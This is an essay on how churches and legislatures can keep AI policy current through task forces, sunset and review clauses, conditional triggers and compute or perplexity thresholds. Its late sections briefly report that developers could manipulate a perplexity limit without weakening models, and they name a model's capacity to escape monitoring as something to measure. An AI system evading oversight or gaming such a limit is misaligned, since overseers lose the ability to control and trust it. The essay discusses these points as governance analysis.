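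The task force has to consider the use of generative AI, which produces text and images, in sermons, liturgies, hiring and theological writing, and to look into the misuse of the church's copyrighted material. It must also put guidelines in its report, so the church will get no official guidelines from it until about three years after asking for them. The mandate is also becoming outdated. The Episcopal Church's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* lists these topics only as examples, so members can also study agents that run a parish's accounts or answer its mail. But none of the examples concerns a system that acts on a church's behalf, and a stricter chair could rule the subject out.

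The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) didn't need to appoint anyone, because its Advisory Committee on Social Witness Policy already had the continuing job of preparing studies for the General Assembly, as the church's *Equipping Hands and Hearts for Ministries of Informed Engagement* explains. The 2024 assembly told the committee to write a policy on AI, and the church's research office surveyed members about it, according to Berkes (2025). For the two years between assemblies, the 2024 assembly pointed congregations to existing church policies and to a set of AI values connected with the United Nations.

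The committee delivered on time, and in the summer of 2026 the assembly approved "The Algorithm and the Almighty", its first social witness policy on AI. *GA 227 At A Glance* (Richardson, 2026) notes that young adult advisory delegates led an amendment that put stronger limits on generative AI in ministry. The policy has to last until June 2028.

The Anglican Church of Canada moved more slowly. At the church's 2025 General Synod, *Artificial Intelligence Use in the Church* (Haynie Ware, 2025) proposed a task force to set "guiding virtues" for generative AI. The accompanying note made the case for a standing body: "Though our values do not change, how they apply to genAI use does." The synod referred the proposal to its council, which meets between synods. On June 14, 2026, the council told the church's head office to appoint a working group to draft terms of reference for the task force,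 which would then study the subject. About a year after the proposal, the church still had no task force.

But at the same meeting the council adopted an interim policy, copied from the Anglican Foundation of Canada, that stays in place until the task force gives its advice. *Task force to consider church AI policy* (Frankling, 2026) reports that Haynie Ware, who moved both resolutions, said borrowing from a trusted partner gave the church some protection while it made its own "good, slow, deliberate" decision. Other small institutions could do the same immediately. The drawback is that the church now follows rules its own members didn't write, and if the task force never finishes, the interim policy will become permanent in practice.

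The US Catholic bishops acted fastest. On September 16, 2026, their Administrative Committee, the conference's board of directors, met AI specialists and people from technology firms. It created a Task Force on Preserving Human Dignity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence under Bishop Oscar Cantú of San José before deciding who else would sit on it. After the meeting, more than a dozen bishops went to Capitol Hill to urge Congress to pass AI safety rules, according to USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two months later, Cantú told the full assembly about plans to educate bishops, work with Catholic universities and press for safeguards in public policy. He said AI had gone from appearing occasionally in the headlines a year earlier to appearing in several every day, according to Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops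 hear update on Church’s efforts to address AI* (2026).

The bishops' conference meets every year, so it isn't a slow-cycle institution. But as in the Canadian church, the quick decision came from a permanent board using power it already had. The task forces had yet to decide anything.

### When the delegates disagree with their delegate

People who volunteer for an AI task force tend to be more interested in AI than the average churchgoer, and may view it more favourably. Mather, Peters-Mathews and Fitzgibbons, three priests in the Episcopal Diocese of Olympia in western Washington, anticipated this. In *48-Hour Resolution #1* (2025), they proposed that their diocese reject any use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in sermons, prayers, liturgies and pastoral care. They also wanted the diocese's deputies to speak at the 2027 convention against any task force resolution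 that favoured using these models in churches. They did not object to the task force itself, and would have accepted a report that recommended strict limits.

This sort of disagreement does little harm when a body is only authorized to study an issue. The Episcopal task force can only recommend, so its opponents will get their debate on the convention floor before anything becomes policy. The Presbyterians had that kind of debate in 2026 and changed the text. The worry is much more serious when a body can speak for the institution or amend its positions. If the task force could issue binding guidelines, parishes might have spent two years building chatbots into their pastoral care before the deputies from Olympia could object.

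Churches could borrow a partial remedy from the AI Act, which lets the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list only if the use no longer poses significant risks and the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. A church could similarly let its committee extend a duty to new systems on its own authority, but leave any loosening to the assembly. This would satisfy the three priests better than it would satisfy a pastor who finds AI useful, because the committee could add restrictions between meetings but not remove them. Where mistakes are easy to reverse, as with software for writing newsletters, a committee should probably be free to loosen duties as well as extend them.

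Companies may also sway the committee. A church body needs technical advice, and firms that sell the technology have much of the expertise. The US bishops' committee met representatives of those firms on the day it set up its task force. The meeting wasn't improper, and the bishops went on to lobby for regulation, but a body that hears mostly from vendors will start to share their view of what is reasonable. An institution can also have its own product to defend. The Olympia proposal criticised EpiscoBOT, a chatbot with Episcopal connections, for writing prayers and sermons full of platitudes.

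Article 68 of the EU AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of every AI provider, take instructions from no one, and publish a declaration of their interests. The Episcopal mandate calls for expertise in AI but has no independence rule. Adding one would take a single sentence, though a strict version might exclude the only software engineer in a diocese who is willing to serve.

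### Bodies without money, and bodies without power

An assembly can create a standing body and then underfund it. The original Episcopal proposal included $50,000, or about $3,300 for each of the 15 proposed members for two and a half years of work, and the adopted mandate includes no amount. EU legislators promised the AI Office "adequate resources" in July 2026 but added that the promise does not affect the normal budget procedure, so whoever writes the budget still decides what is adequate.

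The best-known advisory body to be shut down is the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created it in 1972 to get advice on technology that was independent of the White House and industry. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw it, and its staff produced about 750 reports. After the Republicans won both houses in 1994, they wanted to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. The office cost roughly $22 million a year, and some of them thought it duplicated other agencies' work or was biased against their party. Congress ended its funding, and it closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still exists legally.

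Defenders of delegation can fairly reply that the assembly was exercising the control they had promised it would have. A church can close a committee it no longer wants, but doing so causes damage if the church's position depends on that committee. If a text limits congregations to the systems on a list that the AI office maintains, and the office closes, congregations have to work from a list that nobody updates. After the Presbyterians' World Mission office closed, the 2026 assembly could only appoint a seven-member commission to investigate. A drafter can limit the damage by naming an officer who takes over the body's duties if it disappears, and by writing the main text so that it still works without the list.

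Some institutions may not be allowed to delegate much, but the US limit on delegation is mild in practice. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide any agency it authorises to make rules. The Court has used this test to strike down only two delegations by Congress to the government, both in 1935, and in June 2025 it upheld a broad one over telephone and internet subsidies by six votes to three. An AI law that required an agency to update a list of dangerous uses, with criteria like the eleven in the EU's Act, would very likely meet this test.

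The EU's system of objections would not work in the United States. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote, because Congress can change the law only if both houses pass a measure and send it to the president. American legislators who dislike an agency's update therefore need either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, which gives them a reason to delegate more narrowly than Europeans do. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute just because the reading is reasonable, so an agency that stretches an old definition to cover a new AI system may lose in court years later.

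None of this case law restricts how a church organises itself, but churches have their own constitutions. A United Methodist drafter could propose a committee to study AI and report back in 2028. Letting the committee speak for the church or change its position would first require a change in church law, because only the General Conference has those powers.

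## The case for expiry dates and scheduled reviews

An institution that can't hand much authority to a committee, such as the United Methodist Church, can still include an expiry or review date in its position on AI. The date needs no staff or budget, and because delegates set it when they vote on the position, nobody has to judge later whether AI has changed enough to reopen the subject.

### What happens when nobody acts

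If an institution does nothing, a text with a sunset clause lapses, while one with a review clause stays in force. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in this default, because legislators can extend a temporary law and repeal a permanent one. The default matters a great deal in practice because a busy assembly leaves most things as they are.

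The default also determines who has to win the next vote. Suppose the ELCA, which needs a two-thirds vote both to adopt and to repeal a social statement, adopted one on AI, and members at a later assembly were divided over keeping it:

| Members who want to keep the text | With a review clause | With a sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Ends, if someone moves to repeal it | Ends |
| 50% | Stays | Ends |
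| 70% | Stays | Stays, if someone moves to renew it |

When support is between one-third and two-thirds, the outcome depends entirely on which clause the drafters chose. The range is narrower in an assembly that decides everything by simple majority, but one side still has to get the subject onto the agenda, while the other doesn't have to do anything.

In the first U.S. Congress, James Madison successfully argued for an expiry date on a law that taxed imports. Some members thought a date was unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that without one, the president or a single house could block the repeal.

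### Why a text should have to earn its renewal

An old argument for expiry dates is that they force people to reconsider. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in the *Federalist Papers* that this rule would make legislators debate the army in front of their voters at least every two years, and that the opposition would use each debate to warn the public. Gersen finds the argument plausible but not proven. A legislature could repeal a plainly bad law without any deadline, and members may examine a renewal less closely than a new bill.

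Gersen's own case rests on information. When lawmakers first act on a new risk, they know little about it, and an expiry date brings them back when they know more. If their first judgement was probably wrong, a temporary law has the advantage, and if it was probably right, a permanent one does. The trade-off can be simplified to one line. Let *p* be the chance that a provision will be out of date at the next meeting, *K* the cost of leaving an outdated provision in force because nobody repealed it, and *R* the cost of renewing a good one, including the risk that it lapses by accident. A sunset clause is the better choice if

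*p* × *K* > (1 − *p*) × *R*.

If leaving an outdated provision in force does twice as much harm as having to renew a sound one, an expiry date is worthwhile once the chance of obsolescence exceeds one in three. A paragraph on what chatbots can do will easily pass that threshold within three years, but one on the duty to keep a confidence will not. Expiry dates therefore suit the parts of a position that describe technology and add little to the parts that state values.

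A temporary text can also be easier to adopt. Opponents fight less hard against a measure that ends in three years, and few of them will try to repeal it in the second year. But its supporters have to go through the whole procedure again to renew it. Gersen concludes that neither temporary nor permanent law inherently takes more effort overall, though short terms probably require more votes.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that a rule on AI should expire by default and "earn renewal with evidence" that it reduced the harm it was aimed at. Otherwise, even a badly designed statute is hard to remove, because businesses adapt to it and some come to depend on it. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier gives the example of the American rule that a trucker who stops on the roadside must set out warning triangles, which a driverless truck has nobody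 aboard to do. An expiry date would have made regulators reopen the rule. But the rule worked for decades, and with a two-year expiry officials would have had to renew it more than twenty times before it first caused a problem.

Dickinson and Frazier worry mainly about rules that hold back innovation, and they would rather leave most AI disputes to the courts. An institution that worries more about harm from AI can still use their argument, because an expiry date can end a permission as well as a restriction. With an expiry date, the hypothetical church that allowed digital tools for sermons in 2005 would have had to vote again once the tools could write sermons.

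Legislators can also design a temporary rule as an experiment. The legal scholar Ranchordás argues that lawmakers can test temporary and experimental rules and review them systematically. A denomination could let some dioceses answer requests for pastoral care with AI assistance for three years while others kept to human replies, then compare complaints and response times. In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021), however, Ranchordás warns that poor design often limits what anyone can learn from such trials. If only the keenest dioceses volunteered, a good result might be due more to the volunteers than to the software.

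### Delaying the start

A sunrise clause delays the start of a rule until stated preparations are complete. Frazier, in *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, distinguishes it from an ordinary future start date by its checklist, which might cover whether the agency has staff and money and whether the people who must comply understand what to do. Legislators might want such a clause because an agency may not be ready in time. California's privacy agency fell behind on its deadlines for writing rules under a new privacy law, and a court postponed enforcement.

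In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems should start only after it had confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, and by a fixed date at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates alone. The duties for uses listed in Annex III will now start on December 2, 2027, whether or not the standards are ready.

With a sunrise clause, an assembly that meets every three years can vote now to require every congregation to report its AI systems to head office, and the duty starts when the register opens. Without one, the assembly must either impose the duty before anyone has built the register or wait for the next meeting. Delegates need to name the person who certifies that the register has opened, and to include a backstop date, as the Commission did. Otherwise an office that dislikes the duty can prevent it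 from ever starting by never finishing the preparations.

### Four systems in use

A United Methodist resolution is an official expression of the church for eight years, after which it is "deemed to have expired unless readopted", according to the church law reproduced in the United Methodist Church's *The Conferences*. Resolutions need 60 percent of the vote, so one that only 55 percent of delegates still support will lapse. The church's agencies must also review all valid resolutions and recommend removing material tied to a particular date.

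The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, sets its policies to expire after ten years. Its policymaking assembly, the House of Delegates, meets twice a year, so it isn't slow-cycle, but its review procedure is more thorough than the Methodists'. Each year the presiding officers list the policies due to expire and assign them to the association's expert committees, called councils. A council can recommend keeping a policy, dropping it, keeping part of it or merging it with a newer one, and must briefly justify keeping any of the text. When the House reaffirms or amends a policy, the ten years start again.

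ISO reviews its standards every five years, when the national standards organisations on each committee vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the committee's standards. A full standard can be confirmed any number of times. ISO does set an end date for one lighter kind of document, the publicly available specification, which it issues when a market needs something quickly. The specification lasts three years, and the committee can extend it once for three more. ISO must then turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

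Article 112 of the EU AI Act sets different review schedules for different parts of the law. Once a year, for as long as it holds the power to make delegated acts, the Commission must assess whether to amend the list of high-risk uses and the list of banned practices. By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas and whether the transparency rules and system of supervision need changing. By August 2, 2029, and every four years after that, it must also send Parliament and the Council a review of the whole Act, which must consider whether the EU needs a separate AI agency. If the Commission misses a deadline or finds nothing wrong, the law stays as it is.

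| Text | Interval | If nobody acts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Methodist resolution | 8 years | Expires | Church agencies |
| American Medical Association policy | 10 years | Expires | Expert councils |
| ISO standard | Up to 5 years | Stays | National members of the committee |
| ISO publicly available specification | 3 years, renewable once | ISO withdraws it after 6 years | The committee |
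| AI Act lists of high-risk and banned uses | 1 year | Stay | European Commission |
| AI Act as a whole | 4 years, from 2029 | Stays | European Commission |

The two systems with real expiry dates for ordinary texts also have the longest intervals. In August 2015, no program had yet beaten a professional Go player without a handicap. If a Methodist committee had finished a resolution on AI that month for the May 2016 conference, the resolution would have expired in May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o. Eight years may suit a resolution on farm workers, but a resolution on AI needs to come up for review at the next regular meeting.

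### When the meeting moves

A text with an expiry date lapses unless somebody is there to renew it. When the Methodists postponed their 2020 conference, they could no longer count on renewing their texts in time, and their rule has no exception for a postponement.

The eight-year rule was already slightly awkward because conferences don't fall on the same dates each time. The 2012 conference ended on May 4 and the 2020 conference was due to open on May 5, so on a strictly literal reading, every 2012 resolution would have expired by the day before delegates could renew it. In ordinary times nobody reads the rule that way. Martin, a retired Methodist elder, wrote in *Book of Resolutions guides church ministry* that a 2004 statement on the Lord's Supper was up for renewal at the 2012 conference, two conferences later. But a lenient reading was no longer enough when the 2020 conference did not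 take place, because under the rule's wording anything last adopted in 2012 expired in 2020, four years before delegates could vote on it.

The 2016 resolutions nearly lapsed too. They were due to expire in May 2024, and petitions written for the conference planned for 2020 had no reason to deal with them because they still had four years left. The General Board of Church and Society, the agency that handles social questions, did not assume that the postponement had extended them. According to *36 GBCS Resolutions to General Conference* (2023), a notice on a local church's blog, the agency's board unanimously approved 36 petitions to readopt resolutions that would otherwise have expired because of the delay. These resolutions included the church's main statements on peace and on gun violence.

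The board could file these petitions because of an earlier court ruling. Petitions must arrive 230 days before a conference opens, and organisers had kept the September 2019 deadline based on the original 2020 date. UM News' *Church court says GC2020 delay resets deadlines* reported that in February 2022 the church's highest court ruled that the deadlines "reset with each postponement". That moved the final deadline to September 2023. Delegates met from April 23 to May 3, 2024, a week before the first of the 2016 resolutions turned eight, and readopted earlier statements on the environment, among others. If the organisers had chosen dates in June, the resolutions would have expired before delegates met.

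A second provision did expire in the gap between conferences. A special conference in 2019 gave congregations a limited right to leave the denomination over its rules on homosexuality, until December 31, 2023. The regular conference due in 2020 could have extended or amended that right, but it was delayed until 2024. The United Methodist Church's *Book of Discipline* records that the 2024 conference deleted the expired paragraph.

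With a fixed expiry date, whoever sets the calendar can end a position by moving a meeting, without intending to and without a vote on the substance. Drafters can avoid this by tying the expiry to the meeting instead of the year. That alone would let a text run on indefinitely if the meeting never took place, so it needs an outer limit and someone who can extend it:

> This section ends at the close of the next regular Assembly, or after four years if no regular Assembly has met by then. The Church Council may extend it once, without changing it, for up to two years.

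The power to extend a position is much smaller than the power to amend it, so delegates should find it easier to grant. The Methodists would first have to change their church law, as they would for any delegation of power.

### Setting the terms

An AI text should normally expire or come up for review after one regular meeting cycle. On a three-year cycle, a text that comes up only at every second convention is 81 months old at the vote instead of 45. An interval shorter than the cycle is useful only if a board that meets more often can renew the text. Frazier adds that drafters should settle in advance what margin a renewal needs and whether a renewed text gets another end date or becomes permanent.

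Drafters also have to choose the reviewer. In American states with sunset laws, legislative staff or state auditors usually review the programs, and Mercatus Center (2015), a research group at George Mason University, gives typical intervals of four to twelve years. An outside reviewer matters most when the text created an office, since the people who work there are unlikely to recommend closing it. Reviewers also need to be reminded when a text is due for review. By the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures in America had a committee to report which temporary laws were about to end, and the American Medical Association's annual list serves the same purpose.

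When drafters schedule a review, they most often leave out what evidence it will use. Dickinson and Frazier want the original statute to settle who reviews, which measures count and what findings lead to a change, since otherwise the review can become "bureaucratic pageantry". A church could have its reviewer answer the four questions for an old text, about its facts, categories, requests and cases. Only the question about cases needs data collected from the start. For example, head office could log every parish question that the text failed to answer. Without that log, the delegates in three years will have only their impressions to go on.

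Different parts of a text can expire separately, and each part should have whichever clause would do less harm if everyone forgot about it. A permission is a good candidate for a sunset clause, because if it lapses, the congregation has to ask again. A protection is safer with a review clause, which keeps it in force if the review is missed, because the person it protects may not be at the meeting to defend it. Factual descriptions of AI should expire quickly, but definitions must last as long as the duties that use them. If a definition of "automated reply" lapsed while the duty to check automated replies survived, people would not know which replies to check.

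### Objections

Expiry dates make it harder to plan. A parish that signs a five-year contract for a counselling tool under a three-year permission can't know whether it may use the tool for the full contract. The problem grows when many texts expire together. In 2022 the British government proposed to end most of the EU-derived law still in force on one date unless ministers saved or replaced it. Ollerenshaw warned in *More Haste, Less Speed* (2022) that officials working to an arbitrary deadline would repeal necessary measures without noticing, creating loopholes. In May 2023 the government dropped the blanket expiry and instead listed the laws it wanted to revoke.

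Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, replies that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep reflecting society, and that this gives people more certainty in the long run. A permanent rule that no longer fits the technology also creates uncertainty, because nobody knows how an official will apply it. The British example counts against a mass expiry that nobody had planned for when the laws were made, but much less against an expiry date stated at adoption. A church can protect the parish by adding a sentence that lets existing contracts run for a year after the permission ends. It can also print a list of expired texts, as the Methodists do at the back of their book of resolutions, so that people don't keep quoting them.

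As an expiry date approaches, a faction can also demand something unrelated in return for its votes to renew. Sunset clauses help a controversial law pass by calming critics who fear it will be permanent, as the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) observes, but the promised scrutiny may never come. A Mercatus Center study of American states concludes that sunset reviews are best understood as a way for legislatures to bargain with agencies. How much a faction can extract depends on what happens if the text lapses. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply without it, not on the merits of the temporary one. If a church's AI rules would lapse with nothing to replace them, most delegates will concede a lot to renew them. Drafters can limit those concessions by stating what applies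 after a lapse, such as the general principles in the main text, and by requiring a separate vote on each expiring part.

The most worrying objection for a church is that delegates will renew everything without reading it. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and research on American state sunset laws has produced mixed results. The workload makes this objection plausible. Martin counted more than 350 Methodist statements around 2012. If each lasts eight years and the conference meets every four, about 175 come up for renewal each time, alongside new business. In a survey Martin cited, only 32 percent of pastors said they understood the book of resolutions well.

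A denomination can avoid much of this by putting expiry dates on few texts. If only the fast-changing parts of an AI position expire, delegates review one or two pages instead of a hundred resolutions. They can also borrow the American Medical Association's requirement that the reviewer justify every text it wants to keep, and keep renewals off the list of routine items that pass together without debate. A hurried committee can still write a perfunctory justification, but it has to state under its own name that a three-year-old description of AI is still accurate, and any delegate who uses the technology can check.

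## The case for conditions that change the position automatically

A fixed review date brings a text back to the assembly whether or not anything has changed, and until then the text stays the same even if something unexpected happens. A conditional trigger changes the position when an unexpected development meets its condition, without anyone having to call a meeting.

The main advantage is that delegates settle the question of values once, while few of them have much at stake. A denomination might have to decide, for example, how far software may go in caring for people in distress. If it waits until a thousand parishes have bought a counselling system, much of the debate will be about their contracts and the pastors who chose the product. If delegates vote earlier on what the church will require should such systems become common, they can give more attention to the people seeking help.

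Like general principles, triggers let people with different expectations vote for the same text. Delegates who think AI will soon stall can agree on what the church should do if a system reaches a stated ability, because they don't expect any system to reach it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, saw the same advantage in conditional commitments by AI companies.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Skladany urges legislatures to pass conditional statutes now. If AI caused heavy job losses, extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich would take effect. If employment grew, workers would get better sick leave. Some provisions would work as sliding scales, with taxes on the wealthy rising step by step with inequality. Skladany argues that companies would know in advance how the law would treat them, and that legislators could act without waiting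 to see what happens. But a condition only removes disagreement about forecasts, so legislators who oppose higher taxes on the rich will probably oppose them in a conditional statute too, unless they are sure the condition will never be met.

AI companies adopted a voluntary version of the idea before most legislatures did. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have a certain safeguard in place if a model gains a certain ability. Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for such commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The standard example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The company must then make sure that ordinary users can't easily get that help. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul that year. Skladany objects that such promises don't bind every company, carry no penalties and let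 each company judge what is sufficient.

### The five parts of a trigger

A trigger needs an indicator, a threshold, someone to measure it, a consequence and a way to switch it off. A church might write one like this:

> If more than one in ten congregations report in their annual returns that they use a system that sends messages without a person approving each one, every congregation that uses such a system must name a person to read a sample of the system's messages each month. The duty begins 90 days after the Secretary publishes the figure. It ends if the share stays below one in twenty for two years, or if the Assembly repeals it.

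The EU's AI Act has a trigger with the same parts, which decides when a general-purpose AI model counts as carrying systemic risk:

| Part | Church example | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of congregations using systems that send unapproved messages | Arithmetic operations used to train the model |
| Threshold | One in ten | 10^25 |
| Who measures | Congregations report and the Secretary counts | The developer, which must notify the European Commission within two weeks |
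| What follows | A named person reads a sample every month | The law presumes systemic risk, so the developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| How it ends | The share stays below one in twenty for two years, or the Assembly repeals the duty | The developer persuades the Commission that the model doesn't pose such a risk |

The church's duty starts at one in ten and stops at one in twenty so that it doesn't switch on and off every year when the share hovers around a single threshold. The 90 days give parishes time to find someone to do the reading. Without a way to end the duty, a product that was popular only briefly would leave congregations with a permanent obligation.

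Who determines whether a condition has been met probably matters most. The Secretary in the example only counts answers, so the assembly keeps the power. If the text instead said "when AI systems become capable of giving pastoral care", somebody would have to decide what that means, and would then hold much the same power as a standing body that interprets the text.

### Compute thresholds in law

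Legislators have mostly used one indicator for AI, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which people in the industry call compute. It had clear advantages in 2023. A company has to reserve chips before training begins, so it knows the figure in advance, and a law can apply before the model exists. Bigger training runs had also produced more capable models for years.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also required the Commerce Department to keep those thresholds up to date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could see how well the updating would work.

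The EU chose a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, and lets the Commission change it. California's legislature went back to 10^26 in its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53. The law counts the operations a company uses to refine a model after initial training toward the threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. From January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York adopted the same 10^26 threshold in a law signed in December 2025 and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to follow the field and report annually. SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law.

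### How fast the number goes out of date

A compute threshold goes out of date because engineers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes *C* operations when the delegates vote, then *t* years later it takes

*C* ÷ 6^*t*.

For a capability that needed 10^26 operations on the day of the vote, the figures are:

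| Time since the vote | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| At the vote | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 45 months | 1.2 × 10^23 |

After three years, a company could build a model with that capability using less than half a percent of the operations specified in the law. Starting with a lower threshold helps less than one might expect. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, but after about fifteen months a company could build a model with that capability using fewer operations than even the EU's threshold.

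In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, provided evidence that this had already happened. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's definition of a frontier model excludes models below that line. A 2026 church resolution asking governments to supervise models above 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of that year's releases from one of the leading companies.

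"Most" leaves room for exceptions. One reader in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26. According to the thread, the figure includes the later stages of training, so the company did not fall below the threshold by leaving those out.

The sixfold rate may not hold for small training runs either. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones, so the calculation may overstate how fast the requirement falls. Suppose the gain is sixfold in the first year, fourfold in the second and threefold in the third, as the runs get smaller. The capability would then need 1.4 × 10^24 operations after three years. That is three times the figure in the table but still far below every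 threshold in these laws, so the conclusion holds even if the sixfold rate is considerably too high.

While capable models fall below the compute threshold, more companies cross it because chips get cheaper and budgets grow. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticized Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. Sacks wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later said the leading models were about 100 times above the threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put those models at around 10^27 operations. Kaplan's statement suggests that the gap was smaller for most Claude models.

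The two complaints call for opposite changes to the threshold. If the worry is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, the threshold has to fall each year as that ability takes less compute to achieve. A drafter could require the number to be divided by six every January, though within three years the law would cover a great many small developers. If the worry is whatever the most advanced models might do next, the threshold has to rise with the largest training runs. If a resolution gives only a number, later readers can't tell which worry the delegates had, so they can't update the number faithfully.

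### Replacing compute with perplexity

In late 2026 the two leading American companies argued in public about a better number. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, called a token, across a vast collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and gets feedback on the results. Perplexity measures only the first stage. If *p_i* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

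log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p_i*.

Lower scores are better. OpenAI's figures, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, the typical probability the model gives the right token rises from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

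Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. The proposal was for "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This trigger is unusual because it could in principle hold companies back for years.

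Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it measures what pretraining achieved instead of what went into it. A more efficient pretraining method therefore shows up in the score and can't help a model avoid the threshold. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called perplexity a useful measure with obvious gaps, and quoted a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who thought it much better than compute alone.

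Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own scores, but found three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit.

The most serious problem is that the pretraining score ignores reinforcement learning. Anthropic gives models an overall capability score based on many tests. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results, but their overall scores were 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pretraining results than its o3 model but a lower overall score, 137 against 149. A pretraining limit set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Radar Digital cautions that Anthropic ran these tests under differing conditions and that the companies measure pretraining on different data, but those differences seem unlikely to explain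 why o3 scored 12 points higher.

Companies could also evade the limit. Kaplan argues that they could adjust their training to make the score worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. A cap on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic says that flaws in its own training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes another of Anthropic's points, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

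A more basic difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one company splits the words into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their models score 0.90 and 0.69. The second score is inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities, though neither model is better. A simple fix is to divide by the number of words instead, which would give both models 1.17, but the companies would also have to test on the same text.

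In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity grew about 52% as fast as capability at the leading edge of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading companies, but if it held for them, a limit set at one assembly would let through about a year and a half of ordinary progress by the next one three years later. A perplexity threshold would therefore also go out of date, though perhaps at only half the pace of ordinary progress.

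The companies disagree less than they seem to. Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and Kaplan would keep the perplexity score but add the finished model's abilities, its capacity to escape monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. For a church or a legislature, the exchange mostly shows the risk of copying a number into a text, because within two weeks experts who know these systems from the inside proposed a measure and then listed several ways it could mislead.

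### Other things to measure

A trigger can be based on what a model can do. Developers who publish safety frameworks name in advance the abilities they consider intolerable without safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. To test for one, an evaluator might ask novices to simulate part of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed. Such a test is closer to measuring what people fear than any count of computing operations, and its result remains meaningful when efficiency improves.

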